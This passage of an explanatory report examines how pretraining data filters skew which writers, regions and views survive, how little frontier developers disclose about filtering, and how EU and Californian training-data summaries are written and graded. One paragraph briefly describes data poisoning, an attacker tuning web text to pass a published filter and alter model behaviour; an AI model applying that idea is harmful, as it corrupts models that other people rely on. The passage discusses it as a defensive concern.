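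Gururangan and colleagues then compared the scores with other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, and an article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93. For 12,100 essays from an English exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. They depended far more on the essay's topic, averaging 0.74 for essays on whether advertisements exaggerate and 0.04 for essays on whether students should learn ideas or facts. Under OpenAI's rule, an essay scoring 0.74 has a 12% chance of being kept, while one scoring 0.04 has a 0.2% chance. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

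OpenAI almost certainly didn't know these results, so it could not have put them in a datasheet. It did name its reference collections, and a reader who knew that Wikipedia's editors tend to live in cities might have guessed that rural writing would do worse, but not that an essay question about advertising would have an effect.

All of these figures describe a copy of OpenAI's classifier, and filters can be hard to copy accurately. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American language in training corpora, rebuilt a filter from PaLM, a Google language model. The study had to substitute old books from Project Gutenberg for the intended collection, which was no longer available.

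School locations are also only a rough guide to who wrote an article. *AboutMe* used people's descriptions of themselves, taken from the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites. A program extracted each site's subject, its country and the roles its owner claimed, such as "teacher" or "quilter". *AboutMe* then ran six quality filters and four filters for identifying English on a page from each site. For most of the filters, the paper worked out which pages would remain if the filter kept only the top 10%, and which would be lost if it removed only the bottom 10%.

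If a filter treats a group like everyone else, about 10% of the group's pages should rank in the top tenth of all pages and about 10% in the bottom tenth. With a copy of GPT-3's filter, 38% of the pages by people who called themselves correspondents were in the top tenth, and 33% of those by home inspectors were in the bottom tenth. A classifier trained on Wikipedia put 20% of the pages by women who called themselves "momma" in the bottom tenth. One of the filters for English text removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. These were mostly English pages, but some included passages in other languages or names that the filter didn't recognise as English.

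Nearly all the filters scored individuals' sites higher than organisations', even when the team compared sites on the same subject. One set of hand-written rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. The team had expected organisations to score better because they can pay editors. That guess was reasonable, and a conscientious curator might well have listed a bias towards organisations in a datasheet as a known limitation, which would have misled readers.

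Curators can also be wrong about a filter's purpose, for example by expecting a filter that selects good writing to remove abuse too. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that one such filter, trained on Wikipedia, kept over 90% of the sentences that toxicity filters had flagged, compared with 85% of all sentences.

Newer filters developed from written instructions have similar problems. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5, and the averages from the other two rose more. For each classifier, roughly 5–7% of the pages scored 2 or less originally but met the usual threshold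 of 3 after rewriting.

Some of this increase may be deserved, since FineWeb-Edu's prompt penalises disorganised pages and a rewritten page is probably tidier. But a curator who reads only the prompt would not expect an encyclopedic tone to make so much difference. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked students to apply the prompt to 100 pages, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

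### Political, religious and moral views

No published study appears to have measured which moral views a pretraining filter removes. The evidence on political and religious views is indirect, and most of it concerns the topics of texts, the people who wrote them or the text left after filtering.

Gururangan and colleagues ran an extra analysis that included the Republican share of each county's vote in 2016. The average score was about 1.1 points lower for every ten-point increase in that share. Including it made the effects of home values and rural location statistically insignificant, because Republican counties are often rural. The team left it out of the main analysis because they thought wealth and geography were more plausible explanations of how students write than their parents' politics. The extra analysis can't establish which explanation is right, and it doesn't show what any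 student believed.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples from finished corpora in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. In four datasets for pretraining and mid-training, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. In a post-training dataset for Olmo 3, the ratio was 6.3 to one. A model's positions on eight policy issues correlated strongly with those in its training text, although this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

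Ceron and colleagues did not compare these corpora with the text their makers had rejected, so the imbalance could come from the filters or from the people who write on the web. The two corpora they describe as the least curated, The Pile and RefinedWeb, had higher ratios than the pretraining and mid-training data for Olmo 3. This is some evidence against heavy filtering as the cause of the imbalance, but the corpora also differ in their sources.

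Evidence on religion is even harder to interpret. In *AboutMe*, over 30% of pages by people who described themselves as Christian, Catholic or missionaries scored in the top tenth on one of the filters for identifying English. A set of rules about length, repetition and common words removed 16% of atheists' pages, compared with more than a quarter of pages overall. Neither filter was designed to consider beliefs. These groups may simply write a lot of ordinary prose, unlike shops that list their products.

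Bandy and Vincent counted books by religious subject in a later remake of BookCorpus. It had 229 about Islam and 154 about Christianity, while the whole Smashwords site had 1,305 about Islam and 2,671 about Christianity. Selecting free, fairly long books seems to have reversed the order, probably unintentionally. Bandy and Vincent note that a book's subject doesn't establish its author's beliefs, since a book about Islam may be by an atheist.

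Some dataset makers have published their own measurements. *The FineWeb Datasets* includes a table of the words most associated with six religious identities. "Dating" is strongly associated with Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu and Buddhist, but hardly at all with atheist, presumably because dating sites advertise by religion. This reveals little about how the corpus treats anyone's faith. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) adds labels for region and cultural topic to the same corpus. It reports some text for every combination of region and topic it checked, but the amounts differ between regions by a factor of more than 100. Like the work by Ceron and colleagues, these figures describe the text that remains after filtering.

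Measuring the moral effect of a filter would not be very difficult if the curators kept the rejected text. Suppose that a share *q* of the pool expresses some view and that its share in the selection is *r*. A text with that view then has

(*r*/*q*) / ((1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*))

times the chance of being kept that other texts have. If letters advising someone to leave home made up half of the invented company's family letters before selection and a tenth afterwards, this comes to 0.2/1.8, or one-ninth. An auditor would need only a random sample from before the filter and another from after it.

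This ratio can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of how people tend to give it. Letters telling someone to leave might be shorter or blunter, and might score lower under the guide for that reason. The auditor could adapt Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's method by having each letter rewritten to give the opposite advice in the same tone and at the same length, then scoring both versions. If the aunt's letter lost a point when it told her niece to leave, the advice itself would be the most likely reason.

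Someone would still have to decide which views to look for and then label the letters. Two readers may disagree about whether the old friend who says to buy the ticket is advising the woman to leave or only refusing to decide for her. The audit would therefore have its own selection criterion, which the auditors would also need to document.

### Recording effects beside intentions

*Suri* (2024) is a dataset for teaching models to write long texts that follow detailed instructions. Its curators noticed a lot of news and religious writing in their source and wanted more variety. To "downsample" the religious part, they excluded any article in which more than 0.05% of the words were in a particular dictionary of religious terms. They published their reason, the threshold and the name of the dictionary, which is more than most curators do.

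But 0.05% is one word in 2,000, so a single listed word excludes any shorter article, and even a 5,000-word article can have only two. If the dictionary includes "God", the aunt's letter would be excluded because it ends with "God bless you". For texts of ordinary length, this is closer to a ban than to downsampling. The curators may have intended that, or they may not have worked out the threshold's effect. Their stated goal was variety, and a count of the excluded articles by subject would show whether they achieved it.

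Other teams make such a count difficult. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, includes a datasheet stating that the team excluded any web document that scored below 0.8 for quality. The team answered the datasheet's question about raw data with "The original raw data was not kept." Storing so much text is expensive, but without it, anyone who wants to know whose pages fell just below the threshold would first have to reassemble the sources.

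Readers also need a statement of what a filter was meant to do in order to judge the measurements. Gururangan and colleagues argue that the right text depends on what a model is for. A filter that drops a third of home inspectors' pages is a poor choice for a general assistant, since users will eventually ask it about problems like damp walls, but it might be fine for a model that helps with literary criticism. If the invented company wanted its chatbot to put family obligations first, the one-ninth figure means that the guide worked as intended, and readers can argue about whether the company should want that. But the figure is evidence of a mistake if the company only wanted to remove careless writing.

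Curators who publish a filter's effects must choose which groups to measure, and they tend to choose the ones they were already worried about. Probably no curator would have thought to check home inspectors. Publishing the filter's scores for a random sample of the pool, including rejected pages, would let other people choose the groups. If privacy or copyright prevents curators from releasing the text, they can still release the scores with some information about the sources. Gururangan and colleagues kept the student newspaper articles private because many of the writers were minors, but published each school's average score with the data on its surroundings.

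## How often frontier developers disclose their filtering criteria

Outsiders could test those filters because somebody had published the filter, the corpus or at least a usable description. The companies that build the most widely used chatbots publish much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best count of what they disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main AI models, and is the third edition of an index started in 2023 by researchers at Stanford and other universities.

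Three of the questions are about data processing, meaning everything a company does to text between acquiring it and training on it. They cover the methods a company uses, the purpose of each method, and how the company implements it. Five companies earned the point for methods (AI21 Labs, Amazon, DeepSeek, IBM and Writer), and five for purposes (AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Google, IBM and Writer). Only IBM and Writer earned the point for implementation. Alibaba, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned none of the three.

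The 13 companies therefore earned 12 of 39 possible points. Eight of the 12 went to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which don't build the most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI do, or try to, and together they earned one of 15 possible points. Google received that point for purposes.

### What a company has to write to earn a point

Seven of the 13 companies took part in 2025 by writing a report that answered all 100 questions. Wan and colleagues wrote reports on the other six from public documents. Two members of the team scored each answer separately, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Every company then saw its provisional scores and could correct or add to its answers, which raised the average total by almost ten points.

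A zero could mean that the team missed a document, so they also had an AI agent search for material on the six companies that hadn't written reports. The agent found extra material for at most one question per company on training data, computing power and other inputs. Missed documents are therefore unlikely to explain many of the zeros. But the seven companies that wrote their own reports had an advantage, because they could reveal things they had never published before.

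A developer can earn a point by disclosing little. According to the scoring notes beside each answer in the *IBM Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, "removes low quality data" is an acceptable purpose for a processing method. That phrase names a goal every curator shares but doesn't state a criterion.

The question about implementation comes closest to asking for the filtering criteria. A company could answer it acceptably by saying that it uses a fastText classifier trained on Wikipedia. Readers would then know the scoring method and the reference text, and could guess which kinds of writing would score well. But the answer would omit the negative examples, the threshold, the share of data removed and the reason for choosing Wikipedia.

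The invented company could probably earn all three points by listing its steps, stating that they remove irrelevant and low-quality data, and explaining that a language model scores each text using an in-house guide. Readers would still not know what the guide rewards or what the cut-off score was.

Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* lists five purposes: removing low-quality data, potentially personal data and toxic data, improving "evaluation integrity", and preparing the data for training. These match five of the six examples of acceptable purposes in the scoring notes almost word for word. Writer received the point without saying which purpose each method served, although the question asks for this.

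Small differences in wording can also decide a score. Amazon named three steps, "data filtering, deduplication, and enrichment", and the two cloud services it ran them on. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* awards the point for methods, describing these steps as "three high-level data processing methods". Anthropic's entry relies on the Claude 4 system card (a report that a developer publishes on a model at release), which mentions several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* does not award the point, partly because "including" leaves open whether Anthropic used others.

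The rule is sensible, since a company shouldn't get credit for a complete list if the list may be incomplete. But the two sentences are about equally informative, and a reader told that one company disclosed its methods and the other did not would expect a much bigger difference. The high agreement between scorers shows only that they applied the rule consistently.

### What the best and worst answers contain

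IBM's answers are the most detailed. It listed eight processing steps, named the software for most of them and gave some actual cut-offs. For example, it drops documents with a bullet-point ratio above 90% or a symbol-to-word ratio above 10%. These rules are easy to inspect, but few people would argue about them. IBM then scores each document's overall quality with a classifier trained on "a small collection of known high quality documents". The report doesn't say which documents these were or who judged their quality. For four of the eight steps, IBM gave the purpose as improving data quality.

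In other answers, IBM lists DCLM-Baseline, a corpus from the DataComp-LM project, among its largest public sources, so readers can trace part of IBM's idea of quality back to machine-written instructions and popular explanations on Reddit. IBM also estimated that 40% of the documents it acquired were about finance and business, and 7% about education and science. That mix fits a company with many banks as customers, and people who want to use the model for other purposes can take it into account.

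Writer gave the same text for its methods and its implementation. Most of that text names types of software, but two details are closer to selection criteria. Writer removed consumer reviews from its legal data as irrelevant, and when it found near-duplicates, it kept one copy, "prioritizing authoritative sources". Deciding which sources are authoritative is a value choice, and Writer didn't explain how it decided.

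AI21 Labs described a pipeline of "selection, curation, filtering, augmentation and ingestion", which is general enough to fit almost any dataset. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* awards points for methods and purposes but not for implementation. AI21 Labs also disclosed that outside organisations take part in the filtering, but didn't name them or describe what they could change.

DeepSeek disclosed some of its filtering criteria in a statement on how it trains its models. It published the statement while the Chinese government was tightening its oversight of the industry, according to Chow in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*. In the passages quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says it filters out hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and text that may infringe someone's rights. It also says it uses algorithms and manual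 review to reduce the effect of statistical biases on "the model's values". This is unusually direct, since most companies describe filtering as if it had nothing to do with values. But DeepSeek didn't specify which biases it looked for or which values it wanted. It also didn't explain how it defines pornography, which matters because the filtering of C4 removed some pages on same-sex marriage.

DeepSeek was more open about post-training, describing what it wanted from its examples, why it wanted it and roughly how it chose them. It started the reasoning training of its R1 model with a few thousand worked examples and dropped those that were not "reader-friendly". It explained that an earlier model had mixed languages and left its answers unformatted, and that each new example ended with a summary.

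Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records Google's statement that the post-training data for Gemini 2.5 included "vetted instruction tuning data". "Vetted" implies that somebody applied a standard, but the phrase doesn't specify who applied it or what it required.

The table compares six companies' answers on data processing with the six items of a full record. The standard for the last column is lenient. Any partial answer counts, such as IBM's link to a public recipe for filtering web text, but only naming a step does not.

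| Company and model | Points out of 3 | Most specific detail about selection | Items covered at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 3 | Cut-offs for bullet points, ellipses and symbols | 4: reason, reference examples, scoring method, threshold |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 3 | Removed consumer reviews from legal data | 3: reason, instructions, scoring method |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 2 | Outside organisations take part in filtering | 2: reason, who decided |
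| DeepSeek, R1 | 2 | Five kinds of text that it filters out | 1: reason |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 1 | Removed some personal data | 1: reason |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0 | Used deduplication and classification | 0 |

None of the six companies reported what share of the text its filters removed or who wrote the removed text. The index has no question about either, so a company could get full marks without measuring them.

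Another question in the index is more relevant to values because it covers the instructions that companies give to people who write or rate training data. AI21 Labs asks its raters to check the model's answers for several kinds of bias, including "western bias" and political bias, and to rewrite the answers they rate poorly. Writer told its annotators to be neutral, accurate and relevant. Both companies earned the point without publishing their instructions. Anthropic had published instructions for raters in earlier research but got no point, because it was unclear whether the company still used them. IBM earned the point by stating that it had not commissioned any new human data.

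### Whether companies are disclosing less

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The evidence for a decline is weaker than those averages suggest.

Much of the fall occurred because the team scored a different set of companies. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points, to 49, calculated from the changes that Wan and colleagues report for each. The other four companies in the 2025 edition, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, were new to the index and averaged less than 22.

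The questions also changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, while the team reworked 36 and wrote 55 new ones. The team also raised the standard for several points that companies had been earning with useless answers, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation". A company could therefore have disclosed as much as before and lost points. IBM still rose from 64 to 95, and Writer from 56 to 72.

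Participation is better evidence of a decline because it doesn't depend on the team's scoring. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, compared with 30% in 2025. The number that agreed fell from 14 to seven, even though the team contacted more companies in 2025.

Some companies also stopped disclosing particular facts. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training corpus as 1.2 trillion tokens, but in 2025 it gave no figure for its newer model. Mistral lost all 15 points it had earned for training data, computing power and other inputs. But the team had scored an open-weight Mistral model in 2024, which anyone could download and run, and scored a closed one in 2025. Mistral's change of business probably explains much of its lower score.

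The 2024 edition had a question about companies' "selection protocols for including and excluding data sources". In Stanford CRFM's *IBM*, the company's report from that year, IBM answered that it had built its own corpus partly because open collections such as The Pile and C4 had too little text from fields that matter to businesses. The 2025 edition has no such question, which is a loss for the study of selection criteria because a company can now earn every point for data without explaining why it chose its sources.

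All these scores are for the companies' main models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced. Google has published a summary of the training data for its later Gemini 3 Pro models, as EU law requires. The index is a good record of what companies chose to disclose before such summaries were due, but it isn't reliable for judging what any one company discloses now.

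Developers who publish a model's weights don't necessarily disclose how they filtered its training data, and nobody can read a filter's threshold from the weights. Meta and Alibaba both released the weights of the models that the team scored, yet neither earned a point for data processing. *What Carries Forward?* found much the same for open-weight releases in general.

### Publishing the aims but not the text

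Companies are much more willing to describe how they want their models to behave than their training data. Wan and colleagues score companies on four questions about model behaviour, such as which behaviour a company permits or prohibits and what style of response it wants. Companies earned 67% of these points on average. They earned 15% of the points on data properties, which include the training data's size, languages and subjects, or 8% if IBM is excluded. Anthropic earned all four points on behaviour, and OpenAI, Google and xAI each earned three. None of these four companies earned any points on data properties.

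This comparison slightly exaggerates how secretive companies are about selection. The three questions on data processing are in neither group, and companies earned 31% of the points on them, probably because naming a step is easier than revealing what a corpus contains. For implementation alone, the figure is again 15%.

A long, thoughtful and candid document on intended behaviour may still contain no selection criteria. *Claude's Constitution* goes into far more detail about ethics than most institutions do about their own, and critics can quote and dispute specific passages. But readers can't tell from it which web pages Anthropic kept, which texts its classifiers learned to favour or whose letters of advice its models learned from.

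A developer's published policy for its chatbot can conflict with its training data. Suppose a company carefully writes and publishes a policy that its chatbot should help people make their own decisions about their families, and trains the model to follow it. But 90% of the family letters in its training corpus advise people to stay at home. A user who reads the policy would reasonably expect balanced advice and would have no way to find out that the letters lean heavily to one side.

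If a company has published its aims for a chatbot and anyone can test the chatbot against them, it may not matter much which pages went into a filter, at least for conduct that the policy's writers foresaw, since testers can write questions about it. The pages may matter more in situations that nobody foresaw, where the model has to rely more on what it picked up from its training text. Testers who knew what that text contained would also know better where to look for problems.

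Self-interest explains some of the difference. A policy on behaviour reassures customers, and a list of prohibited uses helps a company enforce its terms. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed most about basic matters that users see or that the law requires them to disclose. Describing its filters brings a company little similar benefit and some risk.

### Why developers keep their criteria private

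Companies most often cite competition as their reason for withholding information. Anthropic gave the same answer to 27 of the 100 questions, including those on the purposes and implementation of its data processing. It said the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon declined to disclose information on 33 questions and Google on 30.

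Developers have a genuine competitive reason to keep their filtering methods private. FineWeb-Edu's filter raised exam scores by several points without any change to the model, and a company that spent months finding the right mix of classifiers and thresholds would give its rivals a useful shortcut by publishing it. But this applies mostly to exact methods. A rival would gain very little from learning who wrote a rating guide or which groups lost the most pages to a filter.

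Wan and colleagues consider copyright lawsuits another strong incentive for secrecy. Authors and publishers have sued several developers for training on their work, and Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. A company that lists its sources may give plaintiffs evidence against it. Developers therefore have a reason to hide the pool, and perhaps also the reference texts if they include copyrighted books, but little reason to hide a rating prompt or a threshold, since neither identifies anybody's work.

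Google raised a security concern about disclosures on training data. In data poisoning, an attacker publishes text hoping that developers will train on it and that it will change how their models behave. If a company released its exact classifier and cut-off, an attacker could keep adjusting a page until it passed the filter. For the newest models, this seems a good reason to keep the classifier private or to release it only after a delay. An attacker would learn much less from the reasons for a filter or from a table of the groups it affects.

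Contracts are a narrower obstacle to disclosure. AI21 Labs' suppliers forbid it to name them, and IBM is not allowed to reveal what it pays one of its four suppliers. These terms cover sources and prices, so a company bound by them could still describe its filters.

The usual objections are strongest for the scoring method, the reference texts and the exact threshold. They are much weaker for the rest of a full record, which covers why the company made the rule, who decided on it and what it removed. These parts also reveal the most about whose values shaped the selection, and they are missing or vague in nearly all the answers. Companies may have other reasons for leaving them out. Some have probably never measured what their filters remove, and a company that found it was deleting much of the writing in one variety of English might not want to disclose it.

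Anthropic also objected that naming its sources of licensed data would not necessarily make its development more responsible. That is true, since a company can disclose a bad decision and keep making it. But outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a decision was responsible without knowing what it was.

IBM is the obvious counterexample to the argument that competition prevents disclosure. It sells its model commercially, yet it earned all 34 points for the model's inputs, including those on data, computing power and cost. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* reports that the company donated its data-processing software and the recipe for GneissWeb, a 10-trillion-token dataset, to the Linux Foundation. IBM doesn't release all its training data, because some licences forbid it, but it let an outside firm examine the data for an audit of the company against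 an international standard.

IBM's full marks are slightly less impressive than they look, because several are for questions that didn't apply to it, such as those on how it treats data workers, and one is for explaining that a contract prevents an answer. IBM also hasn't named the reference documents for its quality classifier. It has less to lose from disclosure than a frontier developer. It put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at about $10 million, and nobody would gain a lead in AI by copying that model. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. IBM's example shows that a company can describe its data and stay in business, but not that OpenAI or Google could do so without commercial harm.

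IBM's customers also give it a reason to be open. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a product on somebody else's model. IBM advertises its models to them by pointing out that some rivals trained on pirated data. One company that declined to take part in the index argued that this kind of transparency is inappropriate for firms serving businesses, even though the top three scorers do so. Business customers don't guarantee openness, since Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39. But a bank can refuse to sign a contract until it gets answers about the training data, while an individual chatbot user has no comparable leverage.

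## What European and Californian law makes developers publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. General-purpose models are those that can do many different kinds of task. The rule covers all stages of training, from pretraining to post-training, and applies to open-source models too.

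The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. A company must publish the summary by the day a new model goes on the market. For models it released before the duty took effect, it has until 2 August 2027. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

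### The European template field by field

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form companies have to follow. The Commission published it nine days before the duty took effect, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. The table lists the form's fields and what a reader could learn from each about how a company selected its text.

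| Field | What the company has to provide | What readers learn about selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1–1.2 Company and model | Names, contact details, release date, any model it modified | Nothing |
| 1.3 General characteristics | Size within three broad ranges, types of content, languages, latest collection date | What was left after filtering |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Names of large datasets, a description of the others | The "general approach" to choosing part of a large dataset |
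| 2.2 Private datasets | Whether it licensed any, and names only if publicly known | Almost nothing |
| 2.3 Scraped text | Names of crawlers, dates, kinds of site, the top 10% of domain names | Much of the pool |
| 2.4 User data | Which of its products supplied data | Whether users' own text entered the pool |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Which models generated it | Nothing about models that rated or cleaned text |
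| 2.6 Other sources | A description, including of data that people labelled | Nothing about the labellers' instructions |
| 3.1 Copyright | How it respects requests not to use text | Whose objections it honoured |
| 3.2 Illegal content | A general description of how it removes such content | Nothing about other reasons for removal |
| 3.3 Other processing | Optional details relevant to legal rights | Whatever the company volunteers |

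The template has no field for quality or value criteria. The closest is in 2.1, where a company that used only part of a large public dataset must indicate "the general approach to selecting those parts". This could be important because developers who start from Common Crawl usually keep only a small share of it, and a reader might reasonably expect the answer to describe the quality filter. But a company could answer that it chose certain batches by date and treat any later filtering as preparation, not selection. Even a cooperative company could describe its general approach in half a sentence.

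Several other fields come close to covering data selection but leave it out. Companies give the size of their data after filtering, so one that kept 12 trillion tokens out of 300 trillion ticks the same box as one that started with 12 trillion and kept them all. The field on synthetic data excludes AI models that clean or enrich text, so FineWeb-Edu's developers would probably not have had to name Llama, although its ratings shaped their whole filter. The exclusion is most explicit in the instructions for the field on illegal content, under which measures against such content "do not include data selection practices".

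The Commission deliberately left data selection out of the summary. Under the Act's recitals, which explain its aims, the summary should be comprehensive but not technically detailed, and should take account of trade secrets. To balance these demands, the Commission decided to keep "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" confidential and not to require the exact mix of sources.

That is a reasonable compromise for copyright, the template's main concern, since an author mostly needs to know whether a company took her book. It works less well for the Commission's other stated aims, such as helping companies that build on a model judge the diversity of its data and helping researchers evaluate its limitations. Both groups would want to know if a filter had removed a lot of one variety of English, as C4's word list did, but no field in the template requires a developer to measure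 that.

The invented company could fill in the whole template without mentioning its rating guide. It would describe the book collections, tick a box for the licensed newspapers and list the domain names from which it scraped the most text. A blogger might find her domain on the list and object, which is a benefit. But the woman whose father is going blind would not learn from the template why the chatbot keeps telling her to stay at home.

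Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires companies to keep technical documentation of how they obtained and selected their data, including how they cleaned and filtered it. The AI Office can request this documentation, but companies do not have to publish it. European officials may therefore be able to learn much more about a filter than the people who use the model.

### California's question about purpose

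California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers who offer generative AI to people in the state to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose, and whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified them and, if so, for what purpose.

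This last requirement goes further than anything in the European template because it covers the reason for a filter, but the stated reason can be vague. The invented company could write that it had filtered its letters "to improve the quality of the chatbot's advice". The law has no separate item for the rating guide, the cut-off, the people who chose them or what the filtering removed.

Model Republic's newsletter post *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* complains that Anthropic's answer on sources amounts to little more than the internet and data that people sell to it. This paraphrase is unfriendly, but Anthropic's European summary is about as general. xAI went further than posting a vague answer and sued to block California's law shortly before it took effect, arguing that it would force the company to disclose trade secrets.

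### How researchers grade the European summaries

Summaries written to a common template are easier to compare than companies' usual reports. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) breaks the template into 242 metrics, each a narrow question such as whether a company gives its contact details. An evaluator scores each metric 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies the score by a weight for the metric's importance. For example, the list of scraped domain names has a weight of 25, and the date of the last update has a weight of 1.

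The researchers combine these scores into two percentages and convert each into a letter grade. The transparency grade covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade covers whether people can find it, understand it and act on it, for instance to enforce their copyright. Metrics that don't apply to a model don't count against it. Optional fields count as if they were compulsory, to reward companies that volunteer more information.

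Some metrics are hard to score from outside the company. University researchers cannot check whether a company has listed every kind of text in a secret corpus, so a high score for correctness probably means only that the evaluator saw no mistakes. One researcher scored each summary and another verified the result with him, and they recorded no disagreements. This is a weaker test than having researchers score separately, as in the transparency index.

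After an exhaustive search in January 2026, the team had only five documents to grade.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9%, A | 97.1%, A+ |
| Bielik v3 11B (SpeakLeash) | 88.0%, B+ | 71.1%, C+ |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0%, B+ | 94.7%, A |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5%, B+ | 86.0%, B+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3%, D | 24.5%, F |

Microsoft had not labelled its document as the summary that the law requires, so its grades may be a little unfair. It answered a question about public data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Bria got high grades because it trained its image model only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. It scored 100% for transparency about private data without having to describe what it had licensed.

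None of the most prominent developers had published anything by then, although the duty had applied for five months. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* pointed out that OpenAI and Google had released new models with only brief descriptions of the training data in their model cards. In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) still found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams of open-source developers could publish one, rich companies certainly could.

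### Eighty summaries by December

The team now publishes its grades on *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. On 2 December 2026, the site listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded and 16 still being evaluated. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which the lab could not find one.

Most of this growth came around or after the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It then knew of only one from a Chinese company, MiniMax, but by December it had also graded summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

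The dates on individual summaries fit the same pattern. The Swiss developers of Apertus dated their first summary the day before they released the model in September 2025, when nobody could yet fine them. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began and more than seven months after the model went on the European market. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and dated its summary the day before. The prospect of fines seems to have done more to make developers publish than the legal duty itself.

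Only six of the 64 graded summaries earned an A or A+ for transparency, and none came from a frontier developer. A summary covering two models from Pleias, which develops open models, got A+ for both transparency and usefulness, and the first Apertus summary got A for transparency and A+ for usefulness. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's eight got C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Google's two did slightly better, with C+ for transparency and C for usefulness.

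Companies that answer long voluntary questionnaires about their data have not always published the shorter summary that the law requires in a place that is easy to find. IBM and Writer were among the top scorers in the 2025 transparency index, but four of IBM's Granite models and two of Writer's Palmyra models are on the lab's list of missing summaries. The lab calls the list preliminary. It has trouble finding even the summaries that exist, because companies put them in places such as general help pages. One of the Writer models was also already out by May 2025, so its summary may not be due until 2027.

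### What the grades reward

The grades measure how well a summary fits the template and how much it helps people with legal rights in the data, not whether a company disclosed its value choices. For example, the AI Accountability Lab's scorecard *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gave the summary for one of Anthropic's models 90% for transparency about data processing, although the summary contains no quality criteria. The template's processing section covers only copyright and illegal content, so a company can score well there without mentioning how it chose good text.

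Giving reasons can even lower a company's grade. One metric, with a weight of 10, checks that the company describes its types of content without explaining why it included them. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) marked down an earlier version of the GPT-5.5 summary on this point. Another metric, with a weight of 15, checks that the answer on illegal content leaves out selection practices. But companies score higher on a metric with a weight of 20 if they describe how they chose parts of a public dataset.

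This follows from the template, and it makes some sense, because a novelist who wants to know whether a company used her books doesn't want to read three paragraphs about quality first. The safest place for a developer to explain its selection criteria is the optional field at the end. A company that adds something there gains a point on a metric with a weight of 1.

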